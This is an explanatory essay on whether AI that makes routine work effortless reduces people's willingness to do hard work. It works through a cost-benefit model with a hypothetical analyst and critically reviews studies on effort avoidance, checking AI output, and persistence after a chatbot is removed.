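# Does AI that makes routine work effortless reduce people's willingness to do hard work?

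## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, computer code, summaries and calculations on request, usually within seconds. People used to do much of this work themselves routinely, including writing first drafts of letters, creating spreadsheet formulas and summarizing long documents. One worry is that people who stop doing such work will become less willing to do anything difficult.

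The worry is a chain of claims. AI makes a task quicker and easier, so people do less of it themselves. With less practice, they lose skill and tolerance for difficulty, and eventually they avoid hard work even where AI gives them no help. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, describe most of this chain in terms of friction, by which they mean the experience of difficulty on the way to a goal. They think a moderate amount of friction teaches people to value effort, and they fear a "vicious cycle": where AI replaces effort, people lose the motivation that effort used to build, rely on AI more, and lose more motivation. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose a similar loop, in which each task people hand to AI makes unaided effort feel more burdensome and makes handing over the next task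 more attractive.

Any link can hold while the next one fails. A person may use a calculator for twenty years and lose all fluency in long division, yet be just as willing to work on hard problems. The early links are also much less surprising than the last. People obviously do less of a task once a machine does it for them, but the claim that this effect spreads to work AI has not touched is far stronger and needs its own evidence. Even the cycle that Zohar and colleagues describe concerns only the areas where AI has already replaced effort.

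### How many people this concerns

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's tracking page on workplace use, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in the seven industries with the lowest rates.

The share of workers who use AI depends on how use is defined. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports almost the same share, 45.2%, from a different national survey in May 2026, but also reports that generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours. If AI reduces people's willingness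 to do hard work through repeated use, most workers have so far had little exposure.

Gallup found in the second quarter of 2026 that 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for searching or research, 39% for general assistance or help solving problems, and 16% each for coding and automation. Some of these uses are plainly routine, but problem-solving may not be.

### Routine work and hard work

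Here, a task is routine when someone can specify it fully in advance, has done it many times and can check the result. It is hard when it takes sustained attention and the person doing it has a real chance of failing. A task can be both routine and hard.

Suppose a junior analyst at a retail chain builds a sales forecast every Monday. She spends three hours collecting figures from twelve stores, writing the formulas that link them and finding the cell that broke the total. The work is routine because the steps never change, but in her first year it is also hard, and she often gets stuck. Then her employer buys an AI assistant that builds the workbook from a one-sentence request. She checks it and sends it in ten minutes. She also has to find out why profits fell in the northern stores, and she does not give this task to the assistant. It involves calling managers, weighing conflicting explanations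 and defending her answer to her boss.

Hard work shouldn't be defined as whatever AI cannot yet do, because what AI can do changes too fast. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe that the tasks on which AI overtook human experts between 2023 and 2026 were mostly bounded, well specified and easy to grade. They found that people kept an advantage on long projects and unfamiliar problems, but that this advantage was shrinking too. Where AI overtook experts, it repeatedly went from well below their level to matching or beating it within one to two years. On one set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%. Roughly a year later, models had passed the specialists.

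Defining difficulty by the effort a task demands and the risk of failure, for someone with a given level of skill, keeps the claim's meaning stable, whereas a definition based on what AI can do would change it every year. The availability of AI help is then a separate variable that an experimenter can control. Liu and colleagues, for instance, set fraction problems that any current chatbot can solve and then took the chatbot away. This design stands in for situations in which people must work without AI or judge its output themselves. It does not directly show how they behave on work that AI cannot do.

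### Handing work over, and what that may free

Psychologists call the handover cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated image or setting a phone reminder. Offloading is neither new nor suspect in itself, but the amount of thinking people hand over varies. *Outsourcing cognition*, a taxonomy of offloading, separates assistive aids, which prompt a person who stays in charge of the thinking, from substitutive ones, which supply the answer. The assistant is an aid when the analyst asks it to remind her how a lookup formula works, and a substitute when it delivers the finished workbook. The taxonomy also includes "disruptive" offloading, defined as chronic reliance that erodes memory and self-monitoring. Because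 the definition already includes the harm, this category is of little use in deciding whether the harm occurs.

The opposing claim starts from the same act. The analyst's attention is limited, so whatever she does not give to cell references she can give to the northern stores. Offloading frees working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, as Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) explain in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*. *Embodied cognition and STEM learning*, an overview of research on how people learn science and mathematics, concludes that learners may use the freed resources to solve problems, make inferences or explain things to others. This side can also take some comfort from history, since people have worried that tools weaken the mind at least since Plato complained about writing.

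Zohar and colleagues accept much of this. They don't object to washing machines, power steering or spellcheckers, and they expect people who have already learned to persevere to benefit from the time AI saves. But they argue that earlier devices removed tedium, whereas AI is aimed at intellectual work and removes useful struggle along with the tedium. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether preparing the Monday forecast is just typing or is how a beginner learns how the company's numbers relate to each other.

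The optimistic view also depends on a chain of conditions. The tool has to save the analyst time overall, she has to keep that time and spend it on something harder, and she needs the skill to do the harder work. She might spend the time on the northern stores, but she might also write a second routine report or leave early on Mondays.

### Less effort, less ability, less willingness

Six months later, the analyst no longer builds spreadsheets by hand. This could be any of three things, though her boss might call it a decline.

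She may be spending only ten minutes on the forecast because it now needs only ten minutes. In that case, if the assistant failed when the forecast was due, she would build it by hand as well and as willingly as she ever did. Grinschgl and colleagues note that people tend to offload more when offloading takes less effort and to rely on their own memory when it takes more, as one would expect of a sensible person. This kind of drop in effort is the purpose of the tool, so it cannot count as evidence of harm.

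She may be less able to do the work. When the assistant fails, she works willingly all morning, but the totals come out wrong. Her unaided performance, meaning how well she does with no AI available, has fallen. If she used to have the skill, this is deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes as the wasting of a skill through long disuse. The paper adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. An analyst who joined after the assistant arrived and never built a forecast by hand has failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. A before-and-after comparison can reveal deskilling, but the newcomer has no earlier skill to measure against, so she must be compared with colleagues who trained without the tool.

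Or she may be less willing. She can still build the forecast without a mistake when her bonus depends on it. Otherwise, she puts it off, gives up at the first incorrect total and asks whether someone else could look into the northern stores. Willingness to exert effort is how much effort a person will give to a task of a given difficulty and reward, with skill held equal. It can fall in someone who still cares about learning. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a paper on programming students, relies on a theory of motivation that treats the value of learning and the cost of effort as independent, so a student can value learning and still struggle to justify the effort when a faster route is always open.

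Willingness is also broader than intrinsic motivation, which means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. *Structured multi-criteria model of self-managed motivation in organizations* contrasts this with extrinsic motivation, which comes from sources such as rewards, approval or avoiding criticism. The analyst may have worked hard at spreadsheets for the pay without ever enjoying them.

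| What has changed | The assistant is down and she has a strong reason to finish | Someone offers her a new task, matched to her present skill, at the usual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort, because the task needs less | Builds the forecast as well as before | Accepts and perseveres as before |
| Less ability | Tries as hard as before, but makes more errors or takes longer | Accepts and perseveres as before |
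| Less willingness | Builds the forecast as well as before | Declines more often or quits sooner |

### Measuring the difference

In real cases, the outcomes in the table affect one another. If the analyst has lost skill, the same spreadsheet takes her more effort, and she will avoid it more often even if her willingness to work hard hasn't changed. Someone who barely tries, meanwhile, scores badly and looks unskilled. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) warns that psychologists risk confusing ability with motivation in this way. *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty* (Fleming, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) adds that effort is closely tied to attention, memory and decision-making, so measuring it in isolation requires care.

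Westbrook and colleagues' remedy was to put a price on effort, using a procedure that *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* sets out in detail. Participants first practise a memory task in which they watch a series of items and say whether the current one matches the item a set number of steps back. One step back is easy and four is taxing. They then choose repeatedly between the easy version for a small payment and a hard version for a larger one. Whenever a participant picks the hard version, the payment for the easy one goes up, and whenever she picks the easy version, it goes down. The adjustments converge on the payment at which she values the two options equally. If $1.50 for the easy task is worth as much to her as $2 for the hard one, the extra effort costs her 50 cents. If that price rises after she has used an AI assistant for six months, and the task is no harder for her than before,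 her willingness to exert effort has fallen.

Studies of AI more often measure persistence, which means continuing with a task after it becomes difficult. One test, from *Imagining a Supportive Close Person and Sustained Engagement in a Cognitive Task*, gives people simple computer mazes for up to 25 minutes and lets them stop whenever they like. Other tests record how long people keep at something very hard or impossible; *Cognitive Persistence and Executive Function in the Multilingual Brain During Aging* lists tracing a shape in mirror image and rearranging letters that form no word. Impossible puzzles are useful because no amount of skill will finish them, but people may still quit either because they think they aren't able to do the task or because they think it isn't worth the effort. *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* used impossible puzzles specifically to draw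 out people's beliefs about their own ability.

Liu and colleagues used the skip rate, the share of problems that a participant chose not to answer. They told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability. This seems too strong, because a person who sees no way to solve a problem has less reason to attempt it, even without a penalty. Skipping is better evidence of low willingness when the person could have solved the problem.

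If heavy users of AI turn out to avoid hard work, AI may have caused this, or people who dislike effort may have started using AI sooner. A randomized controlled trial can separate these explanations because it assigns people to conditions by chance. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. In the ideal trial for the analyst's case, an employer would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its new analysts and withdraw it after six months. All the analysts would then build the same forecast by hand and work on an unrelated hard problem. They would repeat the test some weeks later to show whether any difference had lasted.

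Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose analysts who trained without the assistant solve 7 problems out of 10 on average, those who had it solve 6, and the standard deviation is 2. Then d is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium; 0.2 counts as small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the better group scores above the other group's average when d is 0.5, compared with about 58% when d is 0.2 and 50% when there is no difference. So even with a medium effect, many people who used the assistant would outscore many who did not.

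## How people choose between doing the work and handing it over

People preferred easier work long before AI. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that when two courses of action bring the same reward equally often, an animal or a person gradually learns to take the less laborious one. He called this the "law of less work". Hull was writing about physical effort, and later experiments dealt almost entirely with it too. Psychologists assumed that the law also covered thinking, but apparently nobody tested this directly until *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010).

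In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a coloured digit. If the digit was blue, participants said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from one card to the next. In the other it changed nine times out of ten, so participants had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about this difference, but they chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

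People might have chosen the easier deck to finish sooner, make fewer mistakes or please the experimenters. Kool and colleagues removed the first motive by telling everyone that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Fourteen people made more errors on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people had noticed no difference between the decks, even when the experimenters described it afterwards, yet they chose the easier one 71% of the time. People checking subtraction problems also preferred the easier kind, choosing those that needed no carrying 73% of the time.

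Later work supports the basic finding. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that about 800 people chose the easier option 65% of the time on a similar test. People with higher IQ scores avoided the harder option slightly more often, so people do not avoid effort only because they find the task too difficult.

Still, the preference for easier work is only a tendency. Participants in these experiments chose the harder option between a quarter and two-fifths of the time, even though they gained nothing extra from it. Of the 16 people who did the subtraction, nine showed no reliable preference. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took account of each person's skill and found that people were mostly indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, with some preferring the harder one. Psychologists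 also disagree about what people are avoiding. *What matters in making demand-based decisions* lists three candidates: time, errors, and the mental control needed to switch between tasks.

### Effort as a cost

People do crosswords and study for exams, so they don't simply avoid effort. The more common view is that effort has a downside, which people accept when the reward is large enough. Kool and Botvinick (2014) compare the decision to the one between labour and leisure, and point to evidence that people reliably exert mental control only when they have an incentive to. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* describes how people choose a film to watch. Participants made little effort when all the films were attractive. They made more when the films were less appealing and finding a good one mattered more, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

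The same reasoning gives a simple model of the choice between doing a task and handing it to AI. Let v be the value of a right answer, p the chance of getting one and c the cost of the effort. The subscripts u and a stand for unaided and aided. Unaided work also teaches something, and L is the present value of that learning. (If a person learns something from using the tool as well, L is the difference.) Someone who weighs all this up works unaided only if

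p_u·v − c_u + L > p_a·v − c_a

An analyst can build her Monday sales forecast by hand or ask an AI assistant for it. Suppose a correct forecast is worth 10 to her. By hand, she has a 70% chance of getting it right, and the effort subtracts 3 from the value. With the assistant, she has a 95% chance, and the effort subtracts 0.5. Leaving learning aside, the forecast is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 by hand and 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9 with the assistant. Building it by hand is the better choice only if L, the value of what she learns by doing so, exceeds 5.

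Half of that gap comes from the effort she saves and half from the assistant's better accuracy. So even if building the forecast by hand took no more effort than asking for it, she would still need L to exceed 2.5. A newcomer who is learning how the stores' figures fit together might well have an L above 5. L is probably close to zero for someone who has built two hundred forecasts.

The analyst may therefore choose the assistant on the day it arrives, before it could have changed her, so her choice is not evidence that she has become less willing to work. If the assistant breaks down, she builds the forecast by hand, because the unaided forecast is still worth 4 and her alternative is to produce nothing.

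In the model, lost willingness is a rise in c_u with her skill unchanged. This could happen if, for example, ten minutes came to seem the normal time for a forecast. But a rise in c_u is hard to detect from how often she uses the tool, because very different changes can have the same effect on her choice:

| What changes | L must exceed | Value of unaided work, before L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 |
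| Unaided effort costs her more (c_u = 4) | 6 | 3 |
| She loses skill through lack of practice (p_u = 0.6) | 6 | 3 |
| The assistant becomes perfect and effortless (p_a = 1, c_a = 0) | 6 | 4 |
| A correct forecast matters more (v = 14) | 6 | 6.8 |

In all four cases she has the same extra reason to use the assistant, but only the first two make her less inclined to work when it is unavailable. Her employer could also change what she chooses, without changing her, by rewarding forecasts built by hand.

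This is a problem for surveys that link heavy AI use to mental disengagement. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues distinguish a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem from a student who has become generally unwilling to think because routine use has changed how much effort feels worthwhile. The second student's c_u has risen. Among the 299 science and engineering students they surveyed, those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. A rise in c_u would produce this pattern, but students who already disliked effort may have taken up AI more eagerly.

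### Whether to check the tool's answer

People can also take the tool's answer and check it. The analyst should do this when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the effort of checking. If a correct forecast is worth 10 and the tool is right 95% of the time, checking adds at most 0.5 on average. If the tool is right 75% of the time, checking adds up to 2.5. She therefore has less reason to check a more accurate tool.

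Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a formal model on this idea. A recruiter sees a machine's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or make an effort to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and making the effort subtracts C. The recruiter makes the effort only when the machine's assessment puts the candidate's probability of being good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, the recruiter investigates a candidate rated 60% likely to be good, but accepts one rated 90% without investigating. A more precise machine puts fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates less often and misses some of the machine's remaining mistakes. Better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions overall, until it is so good that nobody needs to check it.

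Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing platform at their usual hourly rates. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost never wrong, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications, the recruiters judged the other 32 without feedback, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

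The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each of the three AI groups, accuracy and time are the no-AI group's average plus the estimated difference from that average.

| Help the recruiter had | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
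| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better (85%) AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the poorer AI. But "falling asleep" is a misleading name for this, because they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, and the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application hardly differed between groups. The unusual result is how long recruiters took with the poorer AI. The model doesn't predict this, since a recruiter with no AI has the most reason to investigate. Perhaps people need extra time to weigh a doubtful recommendation against their own view.

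The accuracy result is weaker, because the one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the poorer AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also points out that overruling the 85% AI lowered accuracy by about ten points, so on the whole the recruiters trusted it too little. Recruiters with good AI did slightly better than recruiters with none, contrary to a popular account that Collins quotes.

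The recruiters had their AI throughout the scored part of the task, so the experiment shows how people divide the work when they have an AI tool, but not whether their willingness to work alone had changed.

### What office workers say they do

The recruiters' task lasted about an hour. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) looked at ordinary jobs, through a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 uses, such as writing emails, fixing code or preparing a leaflet for patients. They said they had thought critically in 59% of these, by which they mostly meant setting a clear goal, checking the output or adapting it.

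For each occasion, Lee and colleagues also asked how AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating quality. Most answers were "less" or "much less", ranging from 79% for understanding and organizing ideas to 55% for evaluation. Evaluation had the lowest share partly because people still have to judge the answers AI produces for them.

On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task roughly halved the odds that a participant reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%. Both results fit the model, because someone who trusts the AI expects checking to add little, while someone who knows the subject can check with less effort and catch more mistakes.

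Participants' explanations fit it too. One pharmacist double-checked a professional record because an error might have led to suspension, so v was large. A salesperson with a daily quota reported having little time to think about the output. Fifty-five participants said some tasks were too trivial to need critical thought, and 58 mentioned obstacles to checking, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

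The survey relies on people's own accounts and has no comparison group. Lee and colleagues note that people who reported "less effort" might have done the same thinking with better support, handed the thinking over, thought less altogether, or confused critical thinking with effort in general. Less scrutiny isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may have trusted the AI most on tasks it did well, but the survey didn't measure whether the output was right.

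### Do people judge the savings correctly?

The model describes what a person would do with accurate beliefs. If the analyst thinks that building a forecast by hand takes 4 units of effort when it really takes 3, she will use the assistant unless L exceeds 6. If L is 5.5, she will therefore use the assistant when she should build the forecast herself. She makes this mistake because she has misjudged the effort involved, even though her willingness to do the work hasn't fallen.

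Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, looked for such errors in three experiments with 2,691 people. They wrote 24 tasks that a person could finish alone in under five minutes. The easy ones included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle. The harder ones were longer versions of these.

In the first experiment, people did four tasks each, with an optional chatbot just below the answer box. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for only 33%. On the easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The usage figures include every task where someone typed even one prompt, whether out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had, so they overstate how often people handed over the thinking.

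The second experiment compared how much time and effort people expected the chatbot to save with how much it actually saved. One group predicted how long the tasks would take and how demanding they would be. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned the people in another group to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot. They measured felt effort with a standard questionnaire on a seven-point scale.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
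|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected the AI to halve that time. The real saving was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easy tasks the AI slowed them down by 10 seconds. They also predicted how little effort using the AI would take, but they overestimated how hard it would be to work alone.

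The same team reports similar results in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), with 1,237 participants. AI saved no time overall but saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it lowered felt effort by 0.61 points. The two papers differ in sample size and some tasks, but they share a design, a chatbot and an ethics approval, so treating them as one body of evidence is safer than counting the second as independent confirmation of the first.

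The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well behind the current ones, but a faster model would have changed little. In the smaller study, Yu and colleagues found that it responded in under three seconds and that people spent nearly all their time writing prompts and reading answers. A tool that already has the document open and needs no prompt might save much more time. The results also apply only to very short tasks, since a minute of typing hardly matters on a forecast that takes three hours by hand.

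Using AI on such tasks can be reasonable even when it saves no time, because it can take less effort, although Yu and colleagues call it inefficient. The people they assigned to use AI found the work easier. The AI may also have improved the answers. Before comparing times, the researchers removed wrong and careless responses, discarding 4.7% from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. The case that using AI was a mistake is stronger for people who chose it themselves. In the first experiment, those who chose the chatbot saved no significant time and reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

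A third experiment tested whether experience corrects the error. Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. People who had done no tasks beforehand used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference came from the earlier use of AI.

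This is the closest these experiments come to the feedback loop that worries critics of AI, but it is weak evidence of falling willingness. The effect appeared within a single session, and inertia could explain it, since people may have used the chatbot again only because they had just been using it. Yu and colleagues also asked participants whether the tasks would take more mental effort alone than with AI. If two tasks with AI had raised c_u, those who had just used it should have agreed more strongly, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Months of use might have a different effect.

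### Do people count what they would have learned?

Someone who ignores L will choose the tool too often, even if they know exactly how much time and effort each option takes. There is little evidence on whether people do ignore it. When Lee and colleagues asked people why they had thought critically while using AI, only 13 of the 319 mentioned developing their skills, while 116 mentioned avoiding bad consequences. This suggests that learning is rarely what people think of first at work, though some may value it without having mentioned it. The experiments with small tasks can't settle the question, because adults learn little from problems like adding 27 and 56.

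L can be substantial when people want to learn. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting*, randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries turned off. After eight days the ChatGPT group had learned less on average, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had read. Google Search also helps people, but those who used it had to do more of the selecting and comparing themselves, and they learned more. Because the researchers assigned the tools, the result doesn't show which one people would have chosen had they known about this difference in learning.

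The analyst might also choose the assistant after thinking carefully about learning. Suppose the skill she would gain from making a forecast herself will be worth 8 to her in a year, but she halves that value because she may change jobs. L is then 4, so she uses the assistant. A colleague who never thinks about learning does the same, so their boss can't tell which of them considered it.

Learning is especially easy to overlook when people decide one task at a time. Suppose that building thirty forecasts by hand would give a new analyst a skill worth 200 to her, but building only one or two would teach her almost nothing. With the numbers above, building a forecast by hand leaves her 5 worse off than using the assistant, or 150 for all thirty, so the skill is worth acquiring. But if she decides each week by considering only what that week's forecast will teach her, she will use the assistant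 every time.

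## Do people give up sooner once the AI is taken away?

The analyst who hands her Monday forecast to an AI assistant may only be picking the easier of two options. To learn whether the assistant has changed her willingness to do hard work, we have to take it away and see what she does. Liu and colleagues did this in three randomized controlled trials with 1,222 people, which are probably the most direct test so far of whether using AI makes people give up sooner.

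### Fractions with and without a chatbot

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 354 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each person received $2.60 for about 13 minutes' work on 15 fraction problems. The first problems took a single step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and later ones took up to three. Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and they could click a "skip" button instead of answering. They were told that their pay didn't depend on their score.

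Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 191 people to do the first 12 problems with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar and 163 to do them alone. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot disappeared after the twelfth problem. The instructions had said it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Both groups then did the same three test problems alone. The first was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which requires converting the thirds and quarters to twelfths, adding them to get 11/12, and multiplying by 3/5 to get 11/20.

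People who had been given the chatbot solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone throughout. The chatbot group also skipped 20% of the problems, while the other group skipped 11%. With three problems on the test, that difference amounts to about one extra skip for every four people.

Those extra skips came from a minority, and most people in both groups skipped nothing. The averages and standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report imply that more than 70% of the chatbot group skipped none of the three problems, while between a tenth and a sixth skipped all three. In the group that worked alone, about 85% skipped none.

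This experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out themselves. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But someone who can't do fractions can still copy answers from a chatbot. The rules therefore removed the weakest members of the group that worked alone (41 of 163 people were left out) but kept nearly all of the weakest members of the chatbot group (only 6 of 191 were left out).

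This could explain the entire result. If both groups started with the same share of weak or inattentive people, the rules missed about 42 of them in the chatbot group. The group averages would be the same even if the chatbot had affected nobody, provided that these 42 solved hardly any of the test problems and skipped half, and the other 143 people in the group did exactly as well as those who had worked alone. People who can't solve three fraction problems out of twelve could easily do that badly.

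### Two better-controlled experiments

For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and had everyone solve three easy fraction problems alone before any help was available. They excluded people based on their answers to these problems, which the chatbot couldn't have affected. This removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of those with the chatbot and 12.9% of those without.

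A sudden change on the screen might also have thrown people off, so the group without a chatbot now had a sidebar too. It showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test, just as the chatbot did.

With these changes, both gaps shrank. The chatbot group solved 71% of the test problems and the other group solved 77%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The chatbot group skipped 10% and the other group skipped 7%. If AI had no effect on skipping, a gap at least that large would turn up about 24% of the time (p = 0.239). So the largest of the three experiments does not show that people gave up sooner.

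The third experiment used reading instead of fractions. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed about, for example, whether video-game tournaments count as sport. For each question, they chose one of four answers, usually about how one writer would respond to the other. After one practice question, they answered five questions either with the chatbot or alone, and then three test questions alone. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly. The chatbot group solved fewer questions and skipped more, and neither difference looks like chance.

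| Experiment | Group (people analysed) | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | Chatbot removed (185) | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Alone throughout (122) | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| 2. Fractions | Chatbot removed (308) | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Alone throughout (277) | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | Chatbot removed (85) | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Alone throughout (83) | 89% | 1% | 10% |

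Liu and colleagues count a skipped problem as unsolved, so the lower solve rates partly reflect the higher skip rates. In each experiment, about half of the gap in solve rates comes from extra skips and the rest from extra wrong answers.

The reading result is the clearest statistically, but it is based on very few skipped questions. The 83 people who worked alone skipped two or three questions in total, and the 85 who had had the chatbot skipped about 20. When the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the chatbot group as a check, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, but the difference between the groups remained statistically significant.

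Combining the second and third experiments, weighted by precision, gives a Cohen's d of about 0.17 for skipping (plausible range 0.03 to 0.32) and about 0.24 for solving. These effects, if real, are small, but they followed only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Liu and colleagues suspect that the second experiment affected some people more than the average shows. At the end, they asked everyone in the chatbot group how they had used the chatbot, and most said they had mainly asked it for answers.

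| Use of the chatbot in experiment 2 | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers skipped more than twice as often as people who asked for hints. Liu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to ask for one or the other, and they accept that this comparison doesn't establish cause. People who use a chatbot differently probably differ in other ways too. For example, someone who doesn't care about fractions will take an answer if one is available and click "skip" otherwise.

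Such differences can matter a lot. People who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Neither group used AI during practice, so AI use can't have caused the gap. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more determined to do them.

Liu and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that the groups solved and skipped about the same share of the three easy problems at the start. This suggests that the groups had similar basic skill, but it is a poor check on persistence, because the reported figures imply that only 1% or 2% of these problems were skipped. People who tend to quit when work gets difficult would have had little reason to skip an easy problem.

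Random assignment allows a rough estimate of the effect on answer-seekers without comparing people who made different choices. It implies that about 61% of the people who never had the chatbot would also have used it mainly for answers. If the chatbot affected only this kind of user, they account for the whole difference between the two randomized groups. Dividing by 0.61 turns the six-point gap in solving into about ten points among answer-seekers, and the three-point gap in skipping into about five. The direct comparison in the table gives twelve and six, so that comparison may not be far off. However, the three-point gap in skipping may be due to chance, which would make the estimate based on it unreliable.

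### Out of practice or unwilling?

Liu and colleagues interpret the extra skipping as a loss of persistence and motivation. That interpretation holds only if the two groups were equally skilled when they took the test. Random assignment made them about equal at the start of the fraction experiments, but their skills could have diverged before the test. By then, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 problems unaided and seen corrections for its mistakes, while many in the AI group had been copying answers.

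This practice helped directly on the fraction test. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier problem. The second also contained 2/3 + 1/4, as did another earlier problem. People who had worked alone had therefore usually seen this sum twice already and might have remembered that it equals 11/12. People who had missed this practice may have skipped more problems because they found them harder, even if they were just as willing to work.

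One of the researchers' checks comes closer to holding skill equal by including only people in the second experiment who had solved all three easy problems, about 140 in each group. Those who had been given the chatbot skipped 7% of the test problems and the others skipped 5%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). But the chatbot group solved fewer, 78% against 85%. This looks more like missed practice than reluctance, although a modest difference in skipping could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

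Practice explains the results of the reading experiment less well. The test used new texts, and answering five questions probably does little to improve an adult's reading. People may have got used to the style of question, since most of the questions were about how one author would respond to another. Even so, of the three experiments, this one gives the best reason to think that some people had become less willing to try.

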